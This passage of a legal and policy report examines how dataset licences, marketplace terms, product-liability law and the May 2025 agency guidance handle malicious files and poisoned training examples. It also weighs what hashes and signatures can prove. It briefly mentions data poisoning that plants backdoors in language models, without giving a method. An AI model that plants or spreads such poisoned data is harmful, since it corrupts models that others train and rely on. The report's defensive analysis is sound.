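AWS's form requires the seller to use industry-standard practices to detect harmful code, including, where applicable, scanning the product with up-to-date software before the buyer gets it. This is reasonable for a program of ordinary size but can mean very little for a dataset, because ClamAV can report "OK" for a file it skipped. A provider could therefore truthfully promise to have scanned a huge archive that the scanner never opened. A useful clause would name the scanner and the date of its signatures,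 and require the provider to list any files the scanner could not read. Even that clause would not protect against an HDF5 reference or a poisoned example, because neither has a signature to match.

Most promises apply at a single point in time, usually delivery, but datasets can change afterwards. A one-time purchase from TidyAnalytics includes every new version released over the next twelve months, so a promise tied to the first delivery would not cover most of the files the user receives. Expana's terms may instead leave the first delivery uncovered, because the supplier's duty applies to each "Release", which the terms define as an upgrade or enhancement.

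If scanners learn to recognise a trojan only six months after delivery, a provider who promised that the dataset contained no malicious code broke that promise at delivery, but one who promised only to run a scan may have done everything required. Recording a hash of each file when it arrives helps users answer a provider who argues that the payload got in later, on the user's own machine.

After a breach, AWS's form contract first gives the seller a chance to correct the product, normally within 30 days. If that fails, the buyer can end the contract and get back the prepaid fees for the unused period. A buyer who paid $40,000 for a year and reported the breach after three months would get back $30,000. The buyer has no other remedy except any service credits and whatever it can claim under one other section of the contract, though a stolen password could cost far more than the refund.

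The seller also isn't responsible for problems caused by using the product with third-party software that its documentation doesn't cover. This exclusion would be risky in a data licence. If a malicious Parquet file worked only in old versions of PyArrow, the provider could blame the user's software for a payload that the provider delivered.

### Licences that promise nothing

Free datasets often carry a standard open licence. Three of the best known are the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), the Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement (CDLA-Permissive-2.0) and the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By 1.0). Under all three, the provider offers the data "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability as far as the law allows.

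None of these licences mentions malicious code, because their general disclaimer of warranties already covers it. The Creative Commons licence excludes warranties about errors and hidden defects, whether or not anyone knew of them or could have found them. But it allows a provider to promise more separately. A university could therefore publish a dataset under CC BY and promise on the dataset card that the files contain no scripts or pickles.

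Microsoft's template works similarly. By default, the provider supplies the training data with "all faults and defects", and the user takes the risk, according to Microsoft's commentary. The parties can add certifications about the data's contents or quality in an attachment, and these override the general disclaimer. The cap on liability is optional, so if the parties add a malware certification and leave out the cap, the contract sets no maximum on what the provider could owe if the certification is wrong.

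The template also affects people who are not parties to it. It requires the user to release the trained model under an open-source licence that disclaims the provider's liability. If the data was poisoned, someone harmed by the model's insecure code would face that disclaimer.

NVIDIA's Data Agreement for Model Training, dated August 2025, is much tougher on users. NVIDIA supplies the data as is and excludes even direct damages, including for "computer failure or malfunction", unless the law requires otherwise. The user must also cover any claims others bring against NVIDIA over the user's use of the data. LIBLICENSE's commentary calls excluding direct damages unreasonable and says users have little reason to indemnify a database provider for anything. The provider chose the data and profits from it, so the provider should bear the risk of ordinary use.

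Two other terms in NVIDIA's agreement would hinder a user who found a payload. Users may not disclose test results about the datasets without NVIDIA's written consent, and "test results" could be read to include the results of a malware scan. The agreement also ends as soon as a user joins legal proceedings against NVIDIA over the data, and the user must then destroy every copy. Taken literally, this would require a user who sued over a malicious file to delete the main evidence, though a court would probably expect the user to preserve it.

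Some companies that sell AI training data explicitly decline to promise that it is free of malicious code. Under Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022), which covers speech, text, image and other data, the provider does not warrant that the data is secure or "free of harmful code". Macgence, an Indian company selling the same kinds of data, has almost the same sentence in its own *Data License Agreement*. The two documents share so much wording that they probably come from a common template, so the disclaimer may be there more because of the template than because of anything about either company's data.

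Defined.ai also excludes losses from a "breach of data or system security", the most likely result of a malicious file. It limits any other claim to direct damages, up to the amount the user has paid, but indemnifies users against claims that the data infringes American intellectual property or data-protection rights. Macgence gives an indemnity for intellectual property and accepts almost no other liability, so neither company's indemnity covers the safety of the files.

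TidyAnalytics offers no warranty against malicious code either, but it does warrant that it compiled the data with "commercially reasonable methodologies". A user could argue that a reasonable method includes a malware scan. This would give the user weaker protection than an express promise, and even if the argument succeeded, the terms exclude damages for lost data.

### Agreements that promise something

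Among published data contracts, Expana's terms come closest to a warranty against malicious code. The supplier must ensure that each release mitigates any known virus or vulnerability that has affected the data or its software since the last release. This duty can apply to training data, because the terms let Expana and its customers use the data to train private AI tools.

The terms define "mitigate" as taking the reasonable steps of a prudent IT provider, so despite the word "ensure", the supplier doesn't have to guarantee that those steps work. A supplier who missed a new trojan despite sensible checks would still satisfy the duty. The supplier also gives a general warranty to follow good industry practice, which is useful if the first delivery isn't a "release".

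If the supplier breaks the duty, Expana can claim direct financial loss up to twice the charges for the previous twelve months. It can't claim lost profits or wasted management time, which could be a large part of the cost of an intrusion. There is an indemnity for intellectual property claims but none for viruses.

The small company dammastock provides data through the marketplace of Snowflake, a cloud data platform. Its *Data Privacy Policy* (2026) says only that the company uses "commercially reasonable" measures to ensure that its data is free from malicious code, and the next sentence says the data is supplied as is. Even if a customer who received an infected file could show that the company had taken no measures, they would still have to explain why the as-is sentence didn't defeat their claim.

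Where a provider makes its promise also matters. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, which cancels promises made anywhere else. The clause in Snowflake's *Standard Agreement for Marketplace Products* (2023) excludes additional terms in places such as quotations and online conditions unless both parties sign them. A sales representative's email about virus scanning would probably not be binding. A statement in the product's marketplace listing is safer, because the same agreement says the provider must supply the product in accordance with the listing.

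The table compares the main agreements. The third column gives the general limit on damages, and most of the agreements have exceptions.

| Agreement | Promise about malicious code | Most the user can claim | Provider's cover for third-party claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0, CDLA-Permissive-2.0, ODC-By 1.0 | None | Nothing, as far as the law allows | None |
| Microsoft's template | None, unless the parties add one | No limit, unless the parties add one | None |
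| NVIDIA | None | Nothing, unless the law requires it | None; the user covers NVIDIA |
| Defined.ai | Expressly refused | Amount paid | Intellectual property and data protection |
| Macgence | Expressly refused | Almost nothing | Intellectual property |
| TidyAnalytics | None | Fees for the last 12 months | None |
| Snowflake's standard agreement | None | Twice the fees for the last 12 months | Intellectual property and the provider's own breaches |
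| Expana | Reasonable steps against known viruses in each release | Twice the charges for the last 12 months | Mainly intellectual property |

### What a user could recover under Snowflake's terms

Providers can choose Snowflake's standard agreement for their listings. It is a contract between the provider and the user, and Snowflake is not responsible for the product. Snowflake uses the same agreement for its own data products, according to its Data Terms of Service (Snowflake, 2024), so it sells data without a warranty even though it is a large company with its own security staff.

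Suppose a company licenses a dataset for $40,000 a year under the version dated 17 November 2023 and pays in advance. Ten months later, a file in the dataset steals the company's passwords. Investigators and repairs cost $100,000, the company loses $150,000 in sales while its systems are down, and its customers sue for $200,000. A claim would go roughly like this:

1. Find a breach. Neither party gives any warranty on the product, so the presence of malware doesn't automatically break the contract. The company needs something else to rely on, such as a listing that described the data as scanned or as containing only tables. It could also argue that the provider was negligent.
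2. Sort the losses. The agreement excludes indirect and consequential damages, which will probably rule out the lost sales. Repairs have a better chance of counting as direct damage, although the provider may dispute this.
3. Apply the cap. The provider's total liability can't exceed twice the fees paid and payable in the twelve months before the incident, or $80,000. The company therefore bears at least $20,000 of the repair bill, along with the lost sales.
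4. Deal with the customers separately. The provider has to defend the company against third-party claims that arise from the provider's breach, and pay what a court awards or what the provider agrees in a settlement. The cap doesn't apply to this indemnity, so the provider could owe the full $200,000. But it depends on the breach from step 1.

The cap is twice the fees, so it depends on the dataset's price and has little to do with the possible damage. For the same theft, a user with a $500 licence could recover at most $1,000, and a user of a free dataset could recover nothing.

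Neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applies if the damage arises from gross negligence, willful misconduct, fraud or a violation of law. For breaches of confidentiality, the exclusion still applies but the cap doesn't. A provider who planted the password stealer would therefore face unlimited liability under the agreement, but someone who distributes malware on purpose is likely to use a false name or have no money that a court can reach. The exceptions are more useful against a real company that ignored obvious warnings, because a user might be able to prove gross negligence. The exception for violations of law could also matter a great deal, because the agreement doesn't limit which laws count.

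A user may also end the contract if the provider commits a material breach and fails to fix it within 30 days of written notice. The provider then refunds the fees for the period after the notice. If the user gave notice at ten months, the refund would be about $6,700.

Users can ask for better terms, but providers don't have to agree, according to the Q&A on Snowflake's *Standard Agreement for Marketplace Products* page. The most valuable change would be a short warranty about the files, because steps 1 and 4 require a breach and breaking that warranty would count as one. The next most valuable would be a higher cap for security incidents. Users should also ask for permission to take suspicious files apart, because the agreement bans decompiling the product except where the law permits it.

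Suing may not be worth the cost. Snowflake's agreement sends disputes to courts in Delaware, Defined.ai's to Washington State and Macgence's to India, while TidyAnalytics requires arbitration in Minneapolis. A foreign user whose claim is capped at $80,000 could easily spend much of that amount on lawyers.

### What the law adds when the contract is silent

The law sometimes adds a promise that the parties never wrote down. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods. Under the implied warranty of merchantability in these rules, a merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. A dataset containing code that steals passwords is hardly fit for training a model, so the warranty would help a user if it applied.

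Sale-of-goods law often won't apply to datasets. "Goods" are movable things, and users usually download a dataset under a licence instead of buying a disk. American courts have often treated ready-made software as goods, but information is different. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court contrasted the book with navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.

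*Winter* was about product liability, not the implied warranty, but its contrast between the book and the chart is helpful here. A loading script is software. A column of malware source code is closer to the book. An HDF5 file that a program opens and acts on automatically is somewhat like the chart, and a poisoned example could be compared to either.

Even where the warranty applies, a provider can usually exclude it with the words "as is". LIBLICENSE notes that some states don't allow such exclusions, and that some places require them to be prominent, for instance in capital letters. The warranty therefore helps mainly when someone pays for a dataset and the contract has no disclaimer, which is unusual. The user of a free dataset with no licence is in an even weaker position, because there is no sale.

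Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate rules for "digital content", which apply whether or not data counts as goods. The Act defines digital content as data produced and supplied in digital form, which is broad enough to include a dataset. Paid content must be of satisfactory quality. A consumer can also claim if the content damages their device or other files and the trader could have prevented this with reasonable care. The trader can't disclaim these duties. However, they protect only individuals acting mainly outside their work, such as a hobbyist who buys a set of bird recordings, and not companies that license training data.

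The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so manufacturers can be liable for defects in it even if they were not careless, and no contract can exclude this liability. The Directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of media files, e-books and "mere source code".

The law would probably treat the four payloads differently. A loading script supplied by a business is software, although the provider could dispute this because the script is distributed as source code. Malware stored as text seems to be information. It is unclear whether a malicious HDF5 path is part of a file's contents or more like an instruction. A poisoned example is also information, but a model trained on it is software, so someone harmed by the finished product could have a claim against the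 model's manufacturer.

The dataset's provider might also be liable if the data counts as a component of the model. Under the Directive, a component can be intangible, and some continuous supplies of data, such as traffic information for a navigation system, count as services that form part of a product. It is less clear whether a one-time download of training examples would count as a component.

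Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. If a commercial loading script erased a student's family photographs, the student might be able to recover the loss. A company training a model could not claim if the script stole its passwords. The student would also have trouble claiming for stolen passwords, because stealing data doesn't destroy it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which rules out claims over most volunteers' datasets.

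### Why providers refuse and users ask

A volunteer who shares a dataset for free can reasonably refuse to warrant that it contains no malware, because one infected file could cost thousands of users far more than the volunteer owns. If open licences included such a warranty, many people would stop sharing data.

Commercial providers have a weaker but still reasonable case for disclaiming warranties against malicious code. They often can't check that a dataset is clean, because no screening method reliably finds new malware or poisoned examples. They also can't control which version of a program customers use to open the files. A provider that charges $40,000 may not want to accept liability for an intrusion that costs a customer $10 million.

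Users reply that the provider is still in a better position to prevent the harm because it knows where the data came from and can inspect the original files before packing them into formats that scanners read poorly. One thorough check by the provider also takes less work than the same check by a thousand customers, and a warranty gives the provider a financial reason to do it. LIBLICENSE takes a similar view of errors in databases. It says that an ironclad guarantee of accuracy is plainly unreasonable, but that the provider should promise its best efforts and has less excuse for limiting its liability once someone has reported a problem.

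These positions are easier to reconcile if the contract treats the structure of the files separately from their content. A program can check whether a dataset consists only of Parquet files, with no scripts, pickles or references to outside files, so a paid provider can promise this without qualification and at little cost. Nobody can check as reliably whether any of ten million code samples was written to mislead a model. A user can fairly ask for a description of how the content was screened, prompt notice if the provider later discovers a problem, and a corrected copy, but probably not for a guarantee that the content is safe.

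## What hosts and public authorities require of providers

A provider may have promised the host that its dataset contains no malicious code, even if it makes no such promise to users. Hosts include these promises in their publishing terms mainly to protect themselves, and users can rarely enforce them. Government agencies have advised users to ask providers for a certification, but the wording they suggest does not cover new and undiscovered threats.

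### What providers promise Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation runs Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing AI datasets. Its *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) require providers to warrant that they have the rights to the data, obtained any legally required consents and collected the data ethically, and that the dataset complies with the law. The list of warranties does not include one about malicious code.

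Two other clauses address malicious code. One bans datasets that contain "malware or harmful code", personal data, hateful content or any of several other things. The other covers datasets stored on Mozilla's servers and makes the provider responsible for ensuring, before upload, that they are "free from malicious code".

The clause about stored datasets is strict because it applies regardless of what the provider knew or whether it ran a scan. Mozilla calls this a responsibility rather than a warranty, but the label makes little difference because the provider must cover Mozilla's losses from any breach of the terms.

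Providers can ask Mozilla for an exception to the ban, which would suit a research collection of malware such as SOREL-20M. The provider has to describe the dataset, the lawful basis for sharing it, any permissions and the safeguards. Mozilla can refuse or add conditions, such as restricted access, and its approval covers only that dataset and that use. This is better than a flat ban because Mozilla decides before a scanner flags the dataset. However, the clause about stored datasets has no such exception, so an approved malware collection would technically still break that clause. A careful provider would ask Mozilla to approve the dataset under both clauses.

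### How other hosts compare

Snowflake's provider terms of January 2025 require marketplace providers to warrant that they have the rights to their data and will obey the law. Snowflake's *Provider and consumer Policies* (2025) set security requirements for applications but none for data products. However, providers must deliver data through Snowflake's own sharing system, so users normally query tables inside Snowflake rather than open unfamiliar files. This removes most of the danger from loading scripts and pickles, but not the danger from poisoned examples.

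AWS (2026) also asks marketplace sellers to warrant only their rights and the lawfulness of their products. Data sellers must accept the separate AWS Data Exchange terms, and all sellers must follow AWS's acceptable use policy. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, this policy requires users to prevent malicious activity. Someone who knowingly sold an infected dataset would therefore probably break AWS's rules, whether or not they broke a warranty.

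Databricks, a data-processing company, runs a marketplace that offers datasets and notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code the reader can run. Under its *Data Partner Program Overview* (2023), revised in March 2025, providers warrant their rights and their compliance with the law but otherwise supply their products "as is". Its marketplace policies ban "inappropriate, harmful, or offensive content", which seems to refer more to what people read than to software. The policies also require notebooks to work for every user and produce the advertised results, but they don't mention malicious code, an odd omission for a marketplace whose users run providers' code on purpose.

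A separate acceptable use policy may cover what the main terms leave out. Databricks' *Brickbuilder Partner Network Terms and Conditions* (2026) require partners to follow the company's acceptable use policy and to indemnify the company if they violate it.

| Host | What providers warrant to the host | What its provider rules say about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Rights, consents, ethical collection, lawfulness | Banned, and stored datasets must be free of it |
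| Snowflake | Rights, lawfulness | Not mentioned for data products |
| AWS | Rights, lawfulness | Not mentioned in the seller terms, but a separate use policy applies |
| Databricks | Rights, lawfulness | Not mentioned, but "harmful" content is banned |

Some other hosts do name malicious code in their rules. Datarade, another data marketplace, bars viruses and malware from providers' profile pages in its *Publishing Policies*. Hugging Face restricts content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to an extract on ConductAtlas. The word "generate" could cover training examples that teach a model to write malware, which many definitions of malicious code miss.

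Hosts have much more detailed rules about personal data than about malicious code. Snowflake and Databricks ban sensitive personal data from public products, and AWS requires an additional review of providers who want to sell it. The rules are probably more detailed because privacy laws can expose a host to fines, while a user with an infected file has few ways to get compensation from the host.

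### Review without a duty to review

All four hosts can inspect and remove datasets. AWS may test a product for security problems at any time and remove it for any reason. Mozilla may remove a dataset without notice if it believes the dataset breaks the rules. Snowflake requires providers to submit their products and may review them for abuse and security problems.

Mozilla, Snowflake and Databricks expressly deny any duty to screen datasets. Mozilla (2025) says in its terms for dataset users that it is "not obligated" to do so and that users alone must judge whether a dataset is suitable. AWS's seller terms say only that the company "may" review products.

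Snowflake can publicly mark a product as having passed a review for certain abuse and security issues. The provider may not advertise the review or rely on it for its own compliance. Snowflake accepts no liability if the review missed something, so the mark gives users no claim if the product turns out to be malicious. Databricks similarly warns that its validation of partners' products is not a guarantee and does not replace the customer's own checks.

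Snowflake's providers can also pay for an independent audit, arranged through the compliance company Vanta. The auditor reports on whether the product's security controls are sufficient, and Snowflake can tell users that the product has a report. The provider must give Snowflake 30 days' notice before making changes that could affect the auditor's opinion. The audit is the closest thing to a certification in Snowflake's terms, but it covers how the provider protects its product, not whether each file is free of malicious code.

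Hosts have a good reason to avoid a duty to screen. If a host promised to keep out all malicious datasets, it would break that promise whenever a new trojan got past its scanners. It might respond by accepting only large, well-known providers. If a host became liable only for the datasets it had reviewed, it would have a reason to review fewer.

This does not justify promising nothing. A host that charges fees on sales and can inspect every dataset could promise to run a particular scan and to notify everyone who downloaded a dataset if it later finds a payload. It could keep these promises even when an attacker fools the scanner. Notification would be especially useful because removing a dataset from a marketplace does not remove the copies that users have already downloaded.

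### Whether a user can enforce a promise made to the host

A dataset's users usually cannot enforce the terms its provider agreed to with the host. Under American law, which governs the Mozilla and Snowflake terms, people outside a contract can generally enforce it only if the parties intended to give them that right, not merely because they would benefit from it.

A company can choose to give a third party the right to enforce its terms. In its service terms for virtual desktops, AWS names Microsoft as "an intended third-party beneficiary" that can enforce the rules about Microsoft's software. By contrast, Databricks states that no third party, which includes dataset users, may rely on its agreement with providers to bring a claim. Snowflake states that its right to remove content gives third parties no right to sue and no reason to expect that banned content will be absent.

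A Mozilla user seems to have only a weak argument that the promise of clean files exists for the people who open them, because the promise is in a section about the platform's security, and Mozilla tells both providers and users that the dataset licence is solely between them.

Suppose a free dataset on Mozilla's platform steals a company's passwords, which costs the company $100,000. The provider used a CC BY licence, and Mozilla spends $15,000 on lawyers because of the dispute. The money would probably move like this:

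1. The company claims against the provider under the licence. It gets nothing, because the licence contains no warranty.
2. It claims against Mozilla. The terms exclude liability, and they cap anything that remains at $100 for a user who has paid Mozilla nothing.
3. Mozilla claims its $15,000 from the provider, who promised that the dataset was free from malicious code. None of this goes to the company.
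4. If the provider can't pay, Mozilla could try to recover the money from the company, because Mozilla also requires users to cover its costs from disputes with providers.

The provider's promise therefore protects the host, which never had to load the dataset for training, and not the company that did.

Users can still benefit from a provider's promise to the host. They can report a breach, and the host can then remove the dataset. If they sue the provider for negligence, the terms may help show that the provider knew it was supposed to check its files. Before paying for a dataset, they can also ask the provider to repeat the promise in the licence. A provider that has already told Mozilla its files are clean will find it harder to justify refusing.

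Gathering evidence may be difficult, however. Mozilla forbids users from trying to trace the "individual contributor or source of any data" in a dataset. The rule presumably protects people who donated recordings of their voices. Taken literally, it could also forbid a user from finding out who contributed a poisoned example.

American government bodies that provide data through Snowflake make the broadest promise in these terms. They warrant that their material will not "cause harm to any third party or Snowflake", which would cover a malicious file without defining malicious code. This warranty replaces the indemnity that other providers give, probably because federal law restricts agencies from promising to pay unlimited amounts. But the agencies make the promise to Snowflake, so users would have the same difficulty enforcing it.

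### The joint guidance of May 2025

The May 2025 guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies approaches the problem from the user's side. It is advice and does not oblige anyone to do anything. Before and during training, the NSA and its partners recommend that users:

1. Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before storing it, as far as possible, and don't keep anything suspicious.
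2. Sign the dataset digitally when they accept it.
3. Store it in a database that, where feasible, allows additions but no changes, so that an edited picture becomes a new entry and the original remains.
4. Verify the database before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

Signing the dataset and securing the database protect against tampering after the data arrives, but not against a payload that was already in it. The user's safety therefore depends mostly on the initial check, the step on which the agencies give the least detailed advice. They call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say that it is impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

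The NSA and its partners hold organisations responsible for keeping malicious material out of the data they use. They recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. A bank training a fraud detector could follow this advice, but a small research group training a language model would have too little text left if it did.

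### What "known" leaves out

The agencies suggest that providers certify their systems as "free from known compromised data". The word "known" allows a provider to sign honestly, but it also excludes compromised data that has not yet been identified.

It is unclear who must know of malicious code for it to count as "known". Suppose an antivirus company publishes a signature for a new trojan in March, and in April a provider with a different scanner signs the certification for a dataset that contains the trojan. The certification is false if "known" means known to anyone, but true if it means known to the provider. The wording should therefore name the scanner and the date, as it should in a promise to scan.

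On either reading, the certification does not cover poisoned examples that nobody has discovered. A provider could sign it truthfully even if the dataset contained all 250 documents that created a backdoor in the Anthropic study, as long as nobody had found them.

"Compromised" is also narrower than it looks, because it suggests that someone has tampered with the data. Most of the security flaws that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2, for example, were presumably honest mistakes, so a provider could reasonably leave them in and still sign the certification. "Systems" is a problem too, because a provider's systems could be clean while the copy on a host's servers is not. The certification should identify the exact files it covers.

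Deleting "known" from the certification would make things worse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, accidentally drops the word when it describes providers certifying that their data is "free from compromise". No provider of a large web dataset could know this, because no screening method finds every poisoned example. A user who insisted on this certification would mostly get it from providers who were careless or had misunderstood what they were certifying.

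The agencies' separate proposal for curators omits the word "known" but adds "to the best of their ability", so whether a curator meets it depends on how hard they tried. It covers inaccurate as well as malicious material, so it is almost useless for web text, which is full of mistakes.

Later in the guidance, the NSA and its partners make the more useful suggestion that curators would ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. BigCode's paper on The Stack v2 partly does this by describing its malware scan and what the scan covered. Users learn more from this than from a certificate that a dataset is "free" of malicious code, because they can see what the scan did not cover and check those parts themselves.

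### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash can show that a file has not changed. The common 256-bit hashes have about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can realistically make a different file with the same hash. But a hash is only as trustworthy as its source, because an attacker who takes over a dataset's web page can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature solves this problem. For a dataset with 10,000 files, it could work like this:

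1. The provider computes the hash of each file and puts all the hashes in a list.
2. The provider's software uses a private key, which is a secret number, to create a signature for the list.
3. The user downloads the files, the list and the signature. The user's software checks the signature with the provider's public key, a matching number that anyone can have.
4. The software computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

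If an attacker changes a file, its hash will no longer match the list. If the attacker then updates the list to match, the signature will no longer be valid. To get past both checks, the attacker needs the private key, which the provider should keep away from the host.

The user also has to know whose public key it is. The agencies recommend using trusted certificate authorities, organisations that check a signer's identity and confirm that the key belongs to that signer. They also recommend newer kinds of signature that should resist quantum computers, which might one day forge the older kinds.

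The table shows how a signed list of hashes would deal with several ways in which a payload can get into a dataset.

| What happened | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger bought an expired domain and replaced a picture | Yes |
| Someone stole the provider's password for the host and replaced a file | Yes, if the private key was somewhere else |
| Someone stole the private key and signed a malicious version | No |
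| A file was already poisoned when the provider collected it | No |
| The provider planted the payload | No |

In the last three cases the user would see a valid signature on a harmful file. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of who made a picture or document and how people edited it. These records help users judge whether something is authentic but can't establish that it is true.

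Signatures also stop matching when someone changes a dataset for good reasons. For example, converting the original CoNLL-2003 files to Parquet produces different bytes, so a signature on the originals would not match the converted copy. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. The user then has to trust both the original provider and the person who converted the files.

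Even when the provider is the attacker, a signature can help to prove who supplied the file, though this does little good if the attacker signed under a false name. But if an established company signs both the list of hashes and a statement of how it screened those files, it can't later claim that the statement was about a different version.
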